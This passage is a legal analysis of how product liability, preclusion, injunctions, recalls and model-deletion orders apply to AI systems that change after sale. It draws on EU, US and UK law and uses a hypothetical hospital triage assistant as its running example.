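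Vehicle regulators already use parts of this approach. Tesla sends monthly reports to the Dutch authority RDW, and manufacturers' certificates for managing updates have expiry dates. But a bad monthly figure doesn't automatically suspend Tesla's approval, because an official must first read the report and decide whether to act. That delay may be acceptable for software that changes only when the manufacturer releases an update. A triage assistant that rewrites its memory every day could treat thousands of patients differently before anyone read the report.

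## Who is liable when the product has changed since it was sold

Product liability law traditionally judges a product by its condition when it left the maker. If a kettle is safe when it leaves the factory and the owner later fits a faulty plug, the maker isn't liable for the fire. The rule makes sense for kettles because the maker can't monitor or repair them after the sale. It suits the triage assistant badly, because the provider may replace its model every month and its memory changes as nurses use it. If the assistant harms a patient in its third year, it may by then have little in common with the version the hospital bought.

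The EU has rewritten its rules with such products in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even if the hospital only uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. A patient who has a heart attack in the waiting room could claim, but a hospital that loses money could not, and neither could a job applicant whose only complaint is that a screening tool discriminated against her.

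### How long the maker stays in control

The traditional rule survives in the directive as a defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, or arose afterwards. But this defence fails if the defect is due to any of the following, provided that it was within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for at least one of its functions
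- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification

Control here covers changes the manufacturer makes itself, as well as components, updates and modifications from other firms that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A product also stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. A triage assistant that the provider updates over the internet may therefore remain under the provider's control the whole time a hospital is using it.

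The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. If the hospital's engineers connect their own tool for booking scans (change E), the provider still controls the assistant but could argue that it doesn't control the tool.

Control also affects which date a court uses to judge the product's safety. This is normally the date of sale, but if the manufacturer keeps control, it is the date that control ends. A provider still updating the assistant in 2031 would struggle to argue that the assistant only had to be as safe as people expected in 2027.

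The court must also consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Suppose the assistant's stored notes (change D) lead it to downgrade chest pain in young patients. The provider can't treat this as something the hospital did to a sound product. Even if a consultant told the assistant to do this, that mistake wouldn't reduce what the provider owes the patient for a defective product. The hospital might also be liable for negligence under national law.

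The exception for missing updates is harder to apply. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one can lose the defence. The article covers any update needed for safety, although the recital on this exception is mainly about cybersecurity. An injured patient could therefore argue that the provider should have retrained the assistant when an outbreak changed the mix of patients, or when another firm recalibrated the risk score (change F). The provider would cite the recital for a narrower reading, but a recital cannot override the article's wording, which supports the patient.

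Providers can still use the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including the whole period of control. Under the directive, the four exceptions above limit only the defence that the defect arose later, although the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective presents them as limits on the development-risk defence. A language model provider could therefore still argue that no available test would have revealed a failure, but it would often lose because the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, and a larger test might well have revealed the problem. Countries can also exclude this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products.

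### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law sets the threshold for a substantial modification, so the AI Act's test would normally apply to a high-risk AI system. If no safety rule sets a threshold, the directive applies much the same test as the Blue Guide. A modification is then substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

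It isn't obvious which test applies to a stand-alone assistant that someone modifies in early 2027, before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The Act's definition already exists, but a court might hold that it isn't yet a relevant rule for that product. The choice of test could matter for an unplanned improvement, which might meet only the AI Act's test.

A hospital that connects the scan-booking tool without the provider's consent would have a weak defence if it argued that it only uses the assistant and has never sold one. The directive defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the recitals extend the rules to products made for publicly funded services. Under Recital 40, a product that is substantially modified through software also counts as reaching the market, or entering service, when it is modified.

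The hospital has a better defence if it can prove that the defect is in a part its modification didn't affect. This is fairly easy to prove when a mechanic changes a car's brakes and the airbag fails. With a language model, the hospital would have to show that the tool's description didn't alter the patient's urgency score. It could test this by running the same case with and without the description, if it still had the right model version and the patient's original data.

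### The ten-year limit

Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market or into service. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. If an injury appears too slowly for the person to sue in time, the limit is 25 years.

Suppose the provider sells the triage assistant to a hospital on 10 January 2027. On 1 March 2033, the provider releases an update that counts as a substantial modification.

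| | Assistant as first sold | Modified assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Period starts | 10 January 2027 | 1 March 2033 |
| Normal claims expire | 10 January 2037 | 1 March 2043 |
| Claims for slow-to-appear injuries expire | 10 January 2052 | 1 March 2058 |

An injured person also has only three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If the modified assistant injures a patient on 1 June 2040 and she learns all three that day, the three years end on 1 June 2043. But the ten-year period ends on 1 March 2043, so she must sue by then.

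Updates that are not substantial modifications leave the original period unchanged. Suppose the provider had never substantially modified the assistant but had retrained it every month as planned. If a faulty release on 1 February 2037 injured a patient a week later, her claim would already have expired in January. She would have to rely on other national law, where she might need to prove negligence. A detailed change plan makes this outcome more likely, because changes that the provider foresaw are generally not substantial.

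Another hospital that installed the same assistant in 2035 would probably have its own ten-year period, just as each car has its own period starting from its date of sale. The directive doesn't specify this for software. If courts count from each installation, one faulty release could injure patients at two hospitals, and only the patients at one of them could claim.

Suppose a contractor made the 2033 modification without the provider's consent, and an old fault in a part the contractor didn't change injures a patient in 2040. The contractor has a defence because the fault was not in the part it changed. The provider would argue that its own ten-year liability period ended in 2037 and that someone else's decision shouldn't extend it. The patient could reply that the directive starts a new period for the whole modified product, without limiting it to the contractor or the changed part. The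 provider's reading is fairer to manufacturers, but it would leave this patient with nobody to sue under the directive.

Systems that learn are harder still. Under Recital 40, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, which is dated to when it "is actually made". An engineer can look up the date of a software release, but if an assistant's memory fills with notes over several years, there may be no day on which the assistant clearly became a different product. Any such day could also differ between hospitals. A court can order the provider to disclose its logs, and must presume the product defective if the provider fails to comply. But that presumption doesn't establish when the modification occurred, which the patient may also need to know.

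### Products sold before December 2026

The 1985 directive still governs products that went on the market or into service before 9 December 2026. In the first published text of the new directive, a product sold on that day fell under neither law. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

No article expressly covers an assistant that a provider sold in 2025 and substantially modified in 2028. But under the recitals, the modified assistant is a new product that reaches the market in 2028, so the new directive should apply. According to Product Law Perspective, a later "substantial modification or update" can have this effect. That goes too far if "update" means any update, because an ordinary update doesn't even start a new ten-year period.

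The difference matters because the old directive left the meaning of "product" uncertain, so software companies can argue that the directive doesn't cover them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that the two regimes will run side by side for a time. If two hospitals had identical files but one bought the assistant in 2025 and the other in 2027, their patients would have different rights.

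Patients' rights also depend on national legislation, since an EU directive generally binds private companies only once a country has made it part of its own law. The deadline was 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, twelve countries with drafts and the rest further behind. Several countries then moved at different speeds:

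- **Germany** published its new law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes a late addition that lets courts order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence.
- **Latvia's** parliament adopted its law on 29 October, to take effect on 9 December. The announcement, Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*, specifically includes AI systems.
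- **Sweden** was running late. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a parliamentary committee backed a law that would apply from 1 January 2027, with a vote planned for 25 November.
- **Ireland** had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

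Under the German addition, if a patient were injured after a supplier swapped its model without notice, the court could order the supplier to disclose what it changed, even if the patient had sued only the triage provider. The supplier could still refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal, unlike a defendant's, wouldn't create a presumption that the assistant was defective.

### An approved change that makes the product defective

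A regulator may accept a change that later makes the provider liable. In the earlier behavioural test, the old and new versions of the triage assistant were both 95% accurate, but the new one missorted 20 patients whom the old one had sorted correctly. If the approved change plan limited only overall accuracy, the provider could release the update without losing its approval. But a court deciding liability would ask whether the assistant was as safe as the public at large may expect.

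Following an approved plan is not in itself a defence. The directive exempts a manufacturer if legal requirements caused the defect, but the plan allowed the provider to release the update without requiring it to. A warning to nurses wouldn't be enough either, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

One mistake doesn't prove a defect either, since any tool that is right 95% of the time will miss some patients. The claim is stronger if all 20 patients had heart attacks with mild symptoms and the update made the assistant consistently miss such cases. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider its failure to do so. A patient could argue that triage has this purpose, though the provider might answer that the assistant's purpose is to order the queue.

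Conversely, a provider might skip a required reassessment and release a model that turns out to be safer for every group of patients. The approval may no longer cover the assistant, but that doesn't automatically make the provider liable. If the provider broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court must presume a defect, though the provider can try to rebut this. The recitals apply the same presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. A provider that can't show which version was running may therefore start the case at a disadvantage.

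### The model swap and the new cut-off

In change C, the supplier replaces the language model inside the triage assistant, and the assistant begins to miss sepsis. The provider did not change the software itself and might not have known about the swap. It would probably still be liable, because it had agreed to a service in which another firm supplies and updates the model. That agreement puts the swap within the provider's control, so the defence that the defect arose later fails.

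If the contract instead fixed the model version and the supplier changed the model anyway, the provider could argue that it never consented to the new model. This argument would probably fail as well. Under Recital 18, a component is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer presents it as part of the product, even if another firm supplies it, and a hospital buys the triage assistant and its language model as one product.

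The supplier may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the provider's instructions to the supplier. For example, the new model might work well in general, but the provider's prompt, written for the old model, might make it ignore body temperature. If both firms are liable for a loss of €300,000, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The provider could then try to recover some or all of that amount from the supplier under national law. It can't if it waived that right and the supplier was a small enterprise when it released the model.

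In change B, the hospital lowers the urgency cut-off, so more patients enter the fast queue. If the queue grows from 10 patients to 20 and staff see 10 an hour, the last patient waits about two hours instead of one. Suppose this patient has a heart attack during the second hour.

If the new cut-off is within the range the provider offers, the provider has in effect authorised it, so the hospital doesn't become a manufacturer. The patient can argue that a safe product wouldn't offer a setting that overloads the queue. The provider's best defence is that the assistant worked as described and the hospital had too few staff. A court could accept that, because a long queue isn't necessarily a defect in the software that sorted it.

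Liability is less clear when the hospital sets a cut-off outside the instructions. A manufacturer must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the provider might still be liable even though it never authorised the value. If the settings page accepts any number from 0 to 100, the provider can easily foresee that a busy hospital will choose a bad one. If the hospital had bypassed a block on untested values, its position would be much worse, because it might have made a substantial modification and could also be liable for negligence.

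National law still governs negligence by hospitals, so similar mistakes can lead to different results across the EU. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### American and British rules

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Many courts rely on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private legal body, summarises the case law. The Institute's 1965 rule on strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change from the condition in which the seller sold it. A manufacturer can therefore defend itself by showing that someone else altered the product and that the alteration caused the injury. In many states this defence is weaker if the manufacturer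 could have foreseen the alteration. An AI provider could naturally raise it when a hospital has modified the system, but it would be a poor defence when the provider made the update itself.

Many states also recognise duties after the sale. Under the Institute's 1998 rules, a seller must warn users about a danger if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach users who are probably unaware of it, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Unlike a kettle maker, which may not know who owns its kettles, the triage provider has a list of its hospitals and can put a notice on every screen, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. A seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has started one itself.

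A patient may first have to show that the assistant is a product. The 1998 definition covers tangible goods and other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Stand-alone AI software has to meet that similarity test, whereas the EU directive explicitly includes software. If the assistant doesn't qualify, the patient can still sue for negligence but must prove that the provider was careless. Lawmakers proposed new AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*, but proposals don't change the rules courts apply.

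The UK is still reviewing its law. According to its *Product liability* page, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish its final report late that year. The new EU directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland had the same December deadline as EU member states, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). If a patient in Belfast and a patient in London were both harmed by the same release, the Belfast patient may therefore have stronger rights.

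The Law Commission provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products and to restart the ten-year limit after a producer substantially modifies the product. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) adds that defendants could no longer argue that the defect arose later if they had made or authorised certain modifications, or had failed to supply updates. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a defendant could either accept the alleged defect and pay 50% of the damages, or contest it. This rule might help a patient injured by a model version that no longer exists.

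Existing British law does not settle when the time limit for claims starts if a product has been updated. APIL, a British association of personal injury lawyers, asked whether it runs from the supply of the original product or from the update that the user later downloaded.

### Should liability follow control?

Much of the new directive bases liability on who controlled a change rather than on whether the product is still the same. This is practical because the party in control can usually test a change beforehand, reverse it and keep the records a court will need. It also avoids many arguments about identity. A patient injured by a faulty monthly update doesn't have to prove that the update created a new product, because the provider is responsible for its software either way.

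However, several parties can share control of one change. The supplier decides when to replace its model, the provider decides whether to depend on that supplier, and the hospital decides whether to keep using the resulting system. The directive lets the patient recover full compensation from any liable party. This protects the patient, but a small triage provider may have to pay first for its supplier's mistake.

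Change F is a stronger counterexample. The other vendor controlled the recalibration, but it was improving its own product and may never have heard of the triage assistant. Holding that vendor liable simply because it made the change would discourage improvements. The triage provider seems a better party to hold liable because it can monitor the incoming scores and adapt the assistant. The directive allows for this, since a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products expected to be used with the assistant. Liability here depends on control over the risk, and a party that changed nothing may have that control.

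Tying liability to control can also give providers a reason to abandon their products. If the triage provider permanently gives up the ability to update the assistant, it can argue that later defects are outside its control. Hospitals would then have software that nobody can repair. A court could still find that the assistant was defective when the provider's control ended, because the public's expectations include how long a product should last. A provider that wanted to stop supporting an assistant after two years would then have to make that lifespan clear when selling it. Even that might not be enough if the assistant became dangerous soon afterwards.

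Control is least useful for setting time limits. If liability lasted as long as the provider could send updates, it might never end for a well-supported product but would end for an abandoned one. The directive therefore bases its ten-year limit on whether the product is still the same one, with the odd result that a claim can be barred even when the fault is only a week old. Legislators could instead start the period for each defect on the date of the release that introduced it. Claims for old defects would still expire after ten years, and the provider's version list would usually show the date. To date a fault that the assistant learned from its own notes, a court would need equally reliable records of its memory.

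## When a finding of fault carries over to the changed system

Suppose a court finds that version 14 of the triage assistant gave scores that were too low to urgent patients over the age of 80, and awards one of them compensation. The provider has since retrained the assistant to correct the problem, and the hospitals now run version 15.

How much the finding matters for version 15 depends on how someone uses it. Another injured patient may ask the court to treat the defect as settled, or may offer the earlier failures only as evidence. If the court ordered the provider to stop under-ranking elderly patients, someone may ask it to punish the provider for releasing version 15. A regulator may want the provider to repair the assistant at every hospital.

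A general test of identity works poorly in all of these cases. In Ferrario's triage story, the new fairness constraints could make the system a different one whether or not they reduced the disparities between age groups. If a finding of fault lapsed whenever the system became a different one, a provider could escape it with a failed repair. The updates also introduced a new problem, because the explanations came to mirror the model's outcomes and no longer helped clinicians talk with families.

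### Treating the defect as already decided

In the United States, the doctrine of issue preclusion stops a party from reopening a question it has already lost. It applies only if the same question was actually contested in the earlier case and the court decided it in a final judgment that depended on the answer. Since the Supreme Court decided *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* in 1979, federal courts can let a new claimant use the doctrine against a defendant who lost to someone else, if that is fair to the defendant. English courts generally apply the doctrine only between the same parties or their successors.

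A second American patient whom version 14 ranked too low at another hospital could therefore argue that the defect is settled, though she would still have to prove that the low score caused her injury. A patient scored by version 15 has a much weaker argument, because courts don't apply the doctrine when facts that mattered to the first decision have changed. The patient has to show that the issue is the same, so any real doubt about what the retraining changed favors the provider.

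Preclusion also depends on the wording of the first verdict. If a jury heard claims that the assistant under-ranked the elderly and that its screen was confusing, and answered only that the assistant was "defective", courts usually refuse preclusion because nobody can tell which fault the jury found. A judge could avoid this by asking the jury a separate question about each alleged fault. A settlement generally precludes nothing, because no court has decided the issue. A provider that wins its first case can't use the result against a patient who took no part in it.

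### Earlier failures and later repairs as evidence

Even when a finding doesn't bind anyone, evidence of the failures behind it may help a later patient's case. American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents if they happened under "substantially similar" circumstances. Judges tend to apply this test strictly when the claimant offers the accidents to prove a defect, and more loosely when the claimant offers them only to show that the maker knew of a danger. A patient injured by version 15 might therefore be able to use complaints about version 14 to show that the provider had been warned, even if the judge excludes them as proof that version 15 is defective.

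For a mechanical product, experts compare the part that failed, how it failed and the conditions. Two releases of a conventional program can be substantially similar if the engineers never changed the faulty function. This test works poorly for a retrained model, since retraining may have altered every weight slightly. But the parties can repeat a software failure more easily than a car accident. If version 14 under-ranked 40 elderly patients and version 15 under-ranks 31 of the same 40 when an expert replays their data, the earlier cases seem similar enough to be useful evidence. If version 15 under-ranks only two, they are weak evidence about the current model.

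Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a patient from using the retraining itself as proof that version 14 was bad. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a claimant can't use the measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might delay repairs for fear of helping the people suing them. A repair is also poor evidence of fault, since a careful provider improves products that were already acceptable. The EU's new product liability directive has a related rule that a better version or update doesn't by itself make the earlier product defective.

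Whether Rule 407 applies depends on the order of events. Suppose version 14 injures one patient on 10 March, the provider releases version 15 on 1 April, and a hospital that hasn't installed it injures a second patient on 20 April. The rule covers the first patient's case. It doesn't cover the second's because her injury came after the repair, so she can tell the jury that a corrected version already existed. The first patient can still use the retraining as evidence for other purposes, for example if the provider disputes that a better model was feasible. Many federal courts also admit a company's post-accident analysis, as distinct from the repair that followed. State rules vary, and California doesn't apply its version to strict product liability claims.

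### TiVo's order against EchoStar

When a court orders a company to stop selling a faulty or unlawful product, the company usually changes the product and keeps selling it. American patent courts have often had to decide whether the order still covers the changed product, and the leading case concerns a software update.

In 2004 TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, claiming that its receivers infringed TiVo's patent on recording a television programme while playing it back. *TiVo Inc. v. EchoStar Corporation* (Lourie, 2010), the first appeal ruling on EchoStar's redesign, reports that a jury found infringement and awarded TiVo about $74 million. The trial court then issued an injunction requiring EchoStar to stop making and selling the infringing receivers and to disable the recording function in existing ones, with some exceptions.

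EchoStar rewrote its software instead. The old version searched the broadcast for start codes, built an index from them, and used the index for functions such as rewind. The new version had no index and estimated the right position from the average frame rate. On one series of receivers, EchoStar also removed a buffer that held data temporarily on its way to the hard disk. According to EchoStar, 15 engineers spent 8,000 hours on the redesign, a respected patent firm advised that it did not infringe, and it made the product worse.

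TiVo asked the court to hold EchoStar in contempt. The trial judge found that the new receivers were not "more than colorably different" from the old ones. The patent required software that "parses" the broadcast data, and EchoStar's own experts said that another component, which distinguishes one programme's data from another's, still did this. The judge regarded the other change as little more than a reduction from eleven buffers to ten. He imposed sanctions of nearly $90 million. Lourie and one colleague upheld his decision on appeal, and the third judge dissented.

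In 2011 the full appeal court replaced the test. The court's summary, reproduced in IPBiz's *En banc CAFC tosses two-step KSM analysis in Tivo v. Echostar* (2011), calls the older two-step analysis unsound and sends the question of infringement back to the trial judge. The new analysis starts with the features that the patent owner relied on to prove infringement, as the law firm Finnegan explains, and compares them with the modified features. In outline, it goes as follows:

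1. The court identifies the features that TiVo used to prove its case, and checks whether EchoStar has modified or removed any of them.
2. If it has, the court decides whether the difference is significant. That depends on the kind of product and on earlier technology, and experts can give evidence about it.
3. If the difference is significant, the whole product is more than colourably different. Contempt is then inappropriate even if the new product infringes, as the ruling quoted by the National Law Review makes clear, and TiVo needs a new lawsuit.
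4. If the difference is not significant, the court must still find that the new product infringes.

TiVo had to prove its case on both the difference and the infringement by clear and convincing evidence. The trial judge now had to compare the start-code index with the statistical estimate that replaced it. He could no longer rely on another component that matched the same words of the patent, because TiVo had built its case at trial on the start codes. He never made the comparison. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *Federal Circuit Provides New Rules for Post Injunction Contempt Proceedings*, the parties settled on 2 May 2011, and EchoStar agreed to pay $500 million for a licence.

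However, the full court upheld, by seven votes to five, the finding that EchoStar had disobeyed the other half of the injunction, the order to disable recording, along with the sanctions. That order identified the receivers and the function EchoStar had to switch off, so changing how the receivers recorded was no defense.

### How far the reasoning extends beyond patents

Part of the TiVo test applies generally. According to Finnegan, the main question is whether the new product raises "a fair ground of doubt as to the wrongfulness of the defendant's conduct". The Supreme Court applied the same standard to a bankruptcy order in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019). Contempt is a penalty, and a company that seriously tried to obey deserves a proper trial before a court punishes it. That seems as fair for a triage provider as for a maker of receivers. But effort alone isn't a defence. The 2010 panel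 accepted that good faith can suggest a real difference, but held that a company can be in contempt without intending to disobey.

The comparison of features is harder to apply to an AI system. A patent contains a written list of elements, and the trial record shows which part of the product matched each one. A court that finds an assistant ranks elderly patients too low has no such list. EchoStar's engineers could also name the code they had removed, but the triage provider may know only that version 15 has different weights.

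For a safety order, it is much better to define the "feature" at fault as the tendency to under-rank elderly patients, because the court can measure that tendency in both versions. If the feature is instead the set of weights that produced the low scores, every retraining changes it, and a finding could lapse within a month. Defining the feature by the tendency does depart from the appeal court's approach in TiVo, where EchoStar could get a new trial by significantly changing how the receivers worked, even if customers could do the same things with them.

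The difference comes partly from the purpose of patent law, which encourages competitors to find another way to get the same result. If they fail, money can usually compensate the patent owner. Nobody wants to encourage a triage provider to find another way to under-rank elderly patients, and money is a poor substitute for treating a heart attack in time.

A court can deal with much of this when it writes the order. It could specify the age group, the measure and the pass mark. Or it could follow the TiVo order to disable recording, and require the provider to switch off urgency scores for patients over 80 until it has met stated conditions. The trial judge in TiVo also required EchoStar to get his approval before it introduced future workarounds. For the triage assistant, a similar approval requirement would work like a change plan limited to one fault, although few judges would want to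 review a new model every month.

### HiredScore and the scope of a lawsuit

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the parties disagreed about whether a lawsuit over one AI tool also covered another that Workday bought later. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which many employers use to handle job applications, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs. On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join.

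Workday wanted to limit the collective to people assessed by Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those the job requires. In April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued, Workday had acquired HiredScore and its two AI features: Spotlight, which matches candidates to jobs, and Fetch, which suggests existing employees or earlier applicants. Workday called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", as HR Dive quotes it, and argued that the scoring algorithms differed materially. According to PPC Land, Spotlight considers location, experience and education, for instance, while Candidate Skills Match mainly compares skills.

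On 29 July 2025, Judge Lin ruled that the HiredScore features were part of "Workday, Inc.'s job application platform", the term used in her May order. The People Space's *Workday ordered to reveal AI hiring clients* gives three reasons: Workday had since integrated HiredScore into its offering, the collective covered applications from September 2020 onwards, and its definition depended on what the AI did (scoring, sorting, ranking or screening), not on the product's brand. Workday could leave a customer off its list only if it definitively showed that the customer hadn't received scores or screened candidates with the features.

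Under a version list or a test of descent, the two tools are different systems. The judge grouped them by function, but only to decide who could be notified of the case and join it. She left the differences between the algorithms to the decertification stage, when Workday can argue that the applicants' claims are too different to try together. A broad definition does limited harm at an early stage because the court can narrow it later, whereas applicants who are never notified may lose their chance to claim.

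The ruling does not hold that a fault in one tool proves a fault in the other. If a jury found that Candidate Skills Match disadvantaged older applicants, the people Spotlight had scored would still need their own evidence. No court has found that either tool discriminates. A further ruling in June 2026 was not a final decision on the merits, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In July 2026 the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

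### Recalls by software version

A recall requires deciding which products need a repair, but not who was at fault. In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It defined the recall by software, covering vehicles that ran versions of its fifth-generation driving system earlier than the one released on 7 November 2024. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed across its fleet before filing the recall. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later closed its investigation.

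A version is a convenient boundary for Waymo because it operates the cars and knows what software each one runs. The triage provider could also use versions as the boundary if it hosts the assistant for all 200 hospitals. This would be harder if some hospitals ran their own copies, delayed updates or had retrained the model themselves.

However, installing the remedy on every vehicle shows only that the old version is gone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software again because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported more incidents after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. A recall of version 14 of the triage assistant could likewise reach every hospital and leave elderly patients no safer, unless the regulator also checked how version 15 scored them.

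### Orders to delete derived models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone much further in some cases and ordered companies to delete models they developed from improperly obtained data. Its 2021 order required Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the order required the company to delete those photos too. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to similar terms over data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

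These deletion orders cover models derived from the data because the complaint is about how the company obtained that data. A more accurate face-recognition model would have been just as unlawful, so a behavioural test would be irrelevant. Deleting the model also removes the benefit of the violation, since a company that only had to delete the photos could keep what the model had learned from them.

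The orders leave some difficult cases. The Everalbum order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which would naturally include a model made by further training a tainted one. The order is less clear about a new model trained on fresh photos that the company labeled using the tainted model. No original photo enters the new training set, but the new model still benefits from the old one.

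The FTC has also combined deletion of derived algorithms with limits on use. Its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and barred it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Deletion alone would have left Rite Aid free to buy another system and make the same mistakes. All three cases ended in agreed orders, so the companies could normally still dispute the allegations in a later lawsuit.

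### Three ways to limit the finding against the triage assistant

The court that found version 14 defective could apply its finding only to that version, to the feature or mechanism that caused the harm, or to everything descended from version 14. Each option gives a different result after the provider retrains the assistant.

| Limit | Does the finding cover version 15? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
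| Version | No | The provider can escape the finding with any update |
| Mechanism | Only if the low scores have the same cause | Another cause can produce the same low scores |
| Behaviour at fault | Yes, if it still under-ranks elderly patients | Someone has to define and measure under-ranking |
| Descent | Yes, even if the retraining worked | The provider cannot clear a repaired model |

The table separates mechanism from behaviour because two versions can behave similarly for different reasons. Suppose version 14 relied too heavily on body temperature and missed serious infections in older patients who had no fever. The provider corrects this in version 15, but the new version has also learned that patients from care homes often wait without coming to harm, and it gives them low scores for that reason. A finding of fault about version 14's reliance on temperature would not apply to version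 15, although many of the same patients would wait too long.

For compensation, a finding of fault should usually apply only to the version found at fault. A patient scored by version 14 can then rely on the finding even if version 15 is perfect, but a patient scored by version 15 must show what was wrong with version 15. An order about future conduct is better limited to the behaviour at fault, whatever the version, so that it still applies if a repair fails but no longer applies once a repair succeeds.

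Descent is still most useful for warnings. If the provider had trained an ambulance dispatch tool from version 14, the finding would be a good reason to test the tool on elderly callers, but it would not prove the tool defective. A new model trained from scratch on the same hospital records may learn the same error, even though it does not descend from version 14. A warning should therefore cover models that share the training data as well as those that share weights.

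### Who should prove that the fault is gone

Suppose version 14 under-ranked 12% of urgent patients over 80, and the court orders the provider to bring the rate below 8%. The provider tests version 15 on 200 such patients, and it under-ranks 14 of them, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 3.5% to 10.5%

The true rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 10%, so whoever has the burden of proof loses, whether that is the provider trying to prove that the rate is below 8% or a patient trying to prove that it is above 8%.

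In a contempt case under TiVo, the person accusing the provider would bear the burden of proof. This makes sense when the result is a penalty, but the provider is much better placed to collect the missing evidence. If the true rate is 5%, the provider needs about 730 urgent patients over 80 to have a 90% chance of proving that the rate is below 8%. With 200 hospitals, it could find them quickly, while an injured patient normally has only her own records. A smaller improvement is harder to prove. If the true rate is 7%, the provider needs about 7,400 of these patients for the same chance.

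The provider should therefore have to prove that it has fixed the fault before a court or regulator lifts a restriction on the assistant. In a new claim for damages, once the patient has shown that her version descends from the faulty one, it would be enough to ask the provider for its tests of the repair. If the provider has none, the court could infer that the fault remained. The patient would still have to prove that the assistant caused her injury.

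Providers could object that they would have to keep proving the fault was gone for as long as they sold the product. To prevent that, the order should fix the test in advance and end after, say, three successive releases have passed it. The test should also cover neighbouring groups, because a repair that raises scores only for patients over 80 might leave those aged 75 to 80 at the back of the queue.

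A strict rule that barred version 15 until the provider proved the fault was fully fixed could also do harm, because it would keep version 14 in use while the tests continue. Version 15 has not met the 8% limit, but its whole confidence interval is below 12%, so it is probably better than version 14. The court could let the hospitals switch to version 15 immediately, require nurses to check every low score given to a patient over 80, and leave the finding in force until the larger test is complete.

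To prove or disprove a cure, the parties would need the following records:

- a working copy of version 14, with its instructions, settings and serving software
- the version, settings and stored notes behind each patient's score
- each patient's original data, including the risk score from the other firm's system
- later diagnoses, since a patient who wrongly received a low score looks like any other non-urgent patient until someone follows up
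- all tests of the repair, including those it failed
- the training data and parent model of every version.

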